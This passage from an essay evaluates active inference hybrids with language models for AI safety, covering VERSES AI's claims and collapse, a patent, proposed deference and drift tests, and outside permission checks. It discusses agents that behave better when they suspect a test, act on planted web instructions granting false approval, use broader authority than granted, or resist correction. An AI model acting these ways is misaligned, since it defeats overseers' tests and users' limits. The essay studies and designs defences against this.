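The review was less independent than its subtitle, "Independent Validation Report", suggests. It lists one of its three preparers as a research assistant at VERSES, but VERSES AI's *VERSES® Digital Brain Beats Google’s Top AI At “Gameworld 10k” Atari Challenge* (2025) places the same person at Soothsayer. Soothsayer also became the first certified reseller of Genius, which gave it a commercial interest in the technology.

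VERSES also announced that AXIOM ran 39 times faster than DreamerV3, but in the review it was about 2.2 times faster per step on average. VERSES said that AXIOM needed 7.6 times fewer steps to learn, and multiplying the two gives a factor of only about 16. The two teams may have measured running time differently, but a buyer who saw only the announcement would not have known that.

### The end of AI work at VERSES

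On June 18, 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would stop all AI research and development and look for other business. It blamed a shortage of capital, the state of its product and the time it would take to earn revenue. Friston resigned as chief science officer. The president and the chief technology officer also left, after disagreements with the board over unpaid wages and other matters. VERSES ended its relationship with a "major global investment firm" and a licensing agreement with the company Prodigii.

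The next day, Cboe Canada suspended trading in the shares and began a 90-day review of whether to keep the company listed, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026). The best-known commercial effort therefore ended before it could produce a long record of use. This doesn't count against the safety of active inference, since companies with safe products also run out of money.

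Friston also co-founded Stanhope AI in 2023 with the neuroscientist Rosalyn Moran. Lunden (2026) reported in *Stanhope AI raises $8M for a new approach to AI* that the company was testing its software with drones and robots. But UCLB (2026), which commercialises research from University College London, presents Stanhope's system as an alternative to language models, so success in those tests would not show that hybrids are safe either.

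### A patent for a hybrid

VERSES did design a hybrid, and in August 2025 it received a US patent on a way of specifying an active inference agent in ordinary language. *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent* (Petersen, Heins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which translation software turns a person's description into numerical vectors and stores them in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. Separate software uses a model based on the graph to compute expected free energy, scores the available policies, and so controls a physical or virtual device. The translation software can be a language model, but the patent also covers any other program that does the translation.

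The VERSES patent describes a written model with a separate solver, which is the more promising arrangement for making an agent act on its stated beliefs. The weak point is the translation, because the language model has to interpret preferences such as "avoid spills", and the patent's first claim doesn't require anyone to check its interpretation. Patent examiners judge whether an invention is new, not whether it is safe, so the patent is evidence only that VERSES had such a design.

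Verses AI, Inc. filed the patent application in July 2024. In June 2026 the company said it had tried to sell assets but could not close a deal, so it probably still held the patent then.

### Wen's proposed tests

Wen proposed testing hybrids on the ARC puzzles by measuring safety as well as the number of puzzles solved. The idea comes from AI safety gridworlds, small simulated environments in which an agent can do well at its task while behaving unsafely. Wen suggests three measurements:

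- how the agent responds when a person corrects it in the middle of a task
- how far its preferences drift from the original constraints when it is under pressure to perform
- how closely its written reasoning resembles a person's.

Wen's paper contains no results for these tests, and the studies of PUMA, the sleep coach and the question-asking agents didn't use them. Those systems are sensible ones to test, but each measurement would need more work before it could support a safety claim.

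With correction, the difficulty is that feedback about a puzzle is also useful evidence. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of its solution, and a supervisor who judges solutions correctly 80% of the time tells it that the solution is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the agent should now believe that the solution is right with probability

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

An agent that treats the supervisor only as a source of evidence would keep its solution. If its initial belief had been 60%, it would have fallen to 27% and the agent would have started again. On hard puzzles, where agents are usually unsure, the agent would therefore look obedient even if it had no tendency to defer. A better test would be to order the agent to stop when it is confident and almost finished, so that obeying means losing the puzzle.

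Drift is easier to measure when C is a table of numbers, but a single overall figure can hide an important change. If the preferred probability of a forbidden outcome rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the new distribution diverges from the old one by only 0.014, so testers should check the forbidden outcome directly. When preferences are sentences, the language model can start to interpret them differently even if the wording stays the same. Testers could give the agent the same choices before and after a long task and compare its decisions. In Wen's design, they would also have to test the new agents that existing agents create, because these can start with different preferences.

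Resemblance to human reasoning is the least useful of the three measurements, since fluent reasoning can leave out what produced an answer. Testing whether a reader of the agent's reasoning can predict its next action or notice a planted error would be more informative.

ARC puzzles also give an agent little opportunity to do damage. Testers could add such opportunities, for instance by leaving the answers in a file the agent has been told not to open. Wen invites comparisons with reinforcement learning agents on the same safety measures, but a comparison with an ordinary language model agent would be at least as useful.

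### Progress without active inference

Developers can make a language model safer without adding an active inference layer. Jampani and colleagues cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a small model from 63% to 11.6% by making its training reward depend on both its plan and its answer.

That experiment covered only single messages, and a hybrid built on the trained model might do better still. But much of the case for hybrids depends on their outperforming a language model working alone, which becomes harder as such training improves. An experiment in which a hybrid beat a weak or old model would provide little evidence about whether the extra layer helps a current one.

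Even a low rate of violations is a problem for an agent that does a lot of work unsupervised. An agent that breaks the rules in 3% of test scenarios would have about a 78% chance of breaking them at least once in 50 similar situations in use, if its behaviour in each was independent. The rate in use may be much lower, since ordinary work presumably gives an agent fewer reasons to break the rules than a test designed to provoke violations.

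The rate of violations in use may also be higher than in testing, because a model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason. Suppose a model raises the possibility of a test in 950 of 1,000 scenarios. Even if it breaks no rules in the other 50, its true rate of violations when unsuspecting could be as high as about 6%. Some of those 50 runs may also be uninformative, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. But a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily behave better because of it.

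This also limits safety tests of hybrids, because the language model inside a hybrid reads the same messages and files and can notice the same clues. If it writes the generative model, estimates the probabilities or carries out the chosen policy, it can do that work more carefully during a test than in deployment.

Proponents can point out that a solver made of ordinary code, given the same model and observations, calculates the same scores in a test as in real use. Testers can therefore record the language model's inputs to the solver in both settings and compare them. If the language model puts the chance of a spill at 5% in tests and at 0.5% for similar jobs in real use, the records will show the difference. Overseers of a plain language model agent can't make an equally direct comparison. But this advantage covers only what passes through the solver, and a planner that maximises reward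 offers it too.

### Permissions outside the model

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that training a model to refuse dangerous requests works for text but not for actions. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise them. But whether deleting an account is harmful depends on whether the user authorised the agent to delete it, and the command itself doesn't contain that information.

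They write the requirement as

auth(a) ⊆ A

Here auth(a) is the authority that action a uses, and A is the authority the user granted. An agent that reads one folder through a tool with access to the whole account breaks this rule even if it completes the task perfectly. The usual safety score, which counts how often a model refuses harmful requests and complies with harmless ones, can't detect the violation.

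Li and Zhao draw their evidence from three earlier studies. One tested models trained to reject instructions planted in web pages and documents. A trained model carried out 78% of a set of attacks that avoided the usual warning signs. One of these attacks was a request to demonstrate account deletion on a real user, which the original model refused. The trained models also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original. In another study, even leading models without this training kept to the minimum necessary authority throughout fewer than 15% of requests. One reason is that broad tools are often easier to use. A tool for a single folder requires the agent to name the folder, while a tool for the whole account may need no details.

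Their remedy is to have a program outside the model check each proposed action against its own list of what the user has allowed. The program then permits the action, narrows it or refers it to a person. The check doesn't depend on the model's goals or on whether the model classifies its situation as a test.

A developer can state the granted authority in the prompt and train the model to respect it, so Li and Zhao go too far when they conclude that nobody can build this kind of safety into a model's weights. An outside check is still justified, because a program that blocks every unauthorised action is better than a model that usually avoids such actions.

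An active inference layer would be a poor substitute for that program. Expected free energy weighs outcomes against each other, whereas a permission is supposed to hold whatever else is at stake. Suppose C gives unauthorised access a probability of 0.001 and a missed deadline 0.0005. If the only authorised plan is certain to miss the deadline, its risk is 7.6. A plan certain to use unauthorised access has a risk of 6.9, so the agent chooses that plan, which the outside check would block.

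The layer would be weaker still if it treated permission as a hidden state to infer. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.02 to "the owner allows this", then reads a web page stating that the owner has approved. If it considers such a statement 50 times more likely when the owner has approved than when the owner hasn't, the probability rises to about 0.5. An attacker could write that page. What the agent reads doesn't change a fixed list of permissions.

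Designers could avoid both problems by removing unauthorised policies before the solver scores anything. But the protection would then come from the filter, which would work equally well in front of any other planner.

Active inference could be more useful for the decisions that a permission check leaves open. For example, the check would let an assistant delete a user's folder that holds the only copy of some data, while an agent that tracks its uncertainty might stop and ask. Li and Zhao also consider it an open problem how much authority users must declare and how much a system can infer. An active inference layer that kept a belief about what the user meant to allow could help by asking at the right moment, as long as only the user's answer, and never the agent's own belief, could add permissions. The layer would then complement the permission check, although other planners that calculate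 the value of a question could do the same.

### A fair trial

A trial could settle whether the active inference layer adds anything by comparing a plain language model agent, a reward planner and a hybrid, each with and without an outside permission check. If the hybrid caused less harm than the other two only when the check was off, the layer would be duplicating the check.

All six agents need the same current language model, tools, instructions and computing budget. A hybrid may call its language model many times before each action, so the plain agent should be allowed as much computation to review its own plans. Otherwise the hybrid might perform better only because it used more computation. If people set the hybrid's preferences by hand, the other agents should get the same information about what matters and how much.

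Li and Zhao recommend reporting task success, restraint and resistance to attack separately, because a single score can hide a loss in one behind a gain in another. A trial of hybrids would also have to cover deference and the harm that an agent can do within its permissions:

| Measure | What the testers would check |
|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the agent did what the user wanted |
| Restraint | Whether it used only the access it had, even when a broader tool was easier |
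| Resistance | Whether it ignored instructions planted in files and web pages |
| Harm within permissions | Whether it avoided damaging actions that the rules allowed, such as deleting an only copy |
| Deference | Whether it stopped or changed course on request, including when it was confident and nearly done |

The measures must include task success, because an agent that does nothing would score perfectly on restraint. Testers should record the actions each agent attempts as well as those that succeed, because the permission check would otherwise hide differences between the agents.

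If the plain agent broke the rules in 3% of runs, each set-up would need about 1,500 runs, or about 9,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. If the model suspected a test in 95% of runs and the testers counted only the rest, each set-up would need about 30,000. Making the tasks harder to recognise as tests would cost less than adding so many runs. Testers could, for example, replay jobs from real use on a copy of the system where nothing can do lasting damage.

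Before they start, the testers should publish their measures and the result that would count as success. They should also have no stake in selling any of the agents.
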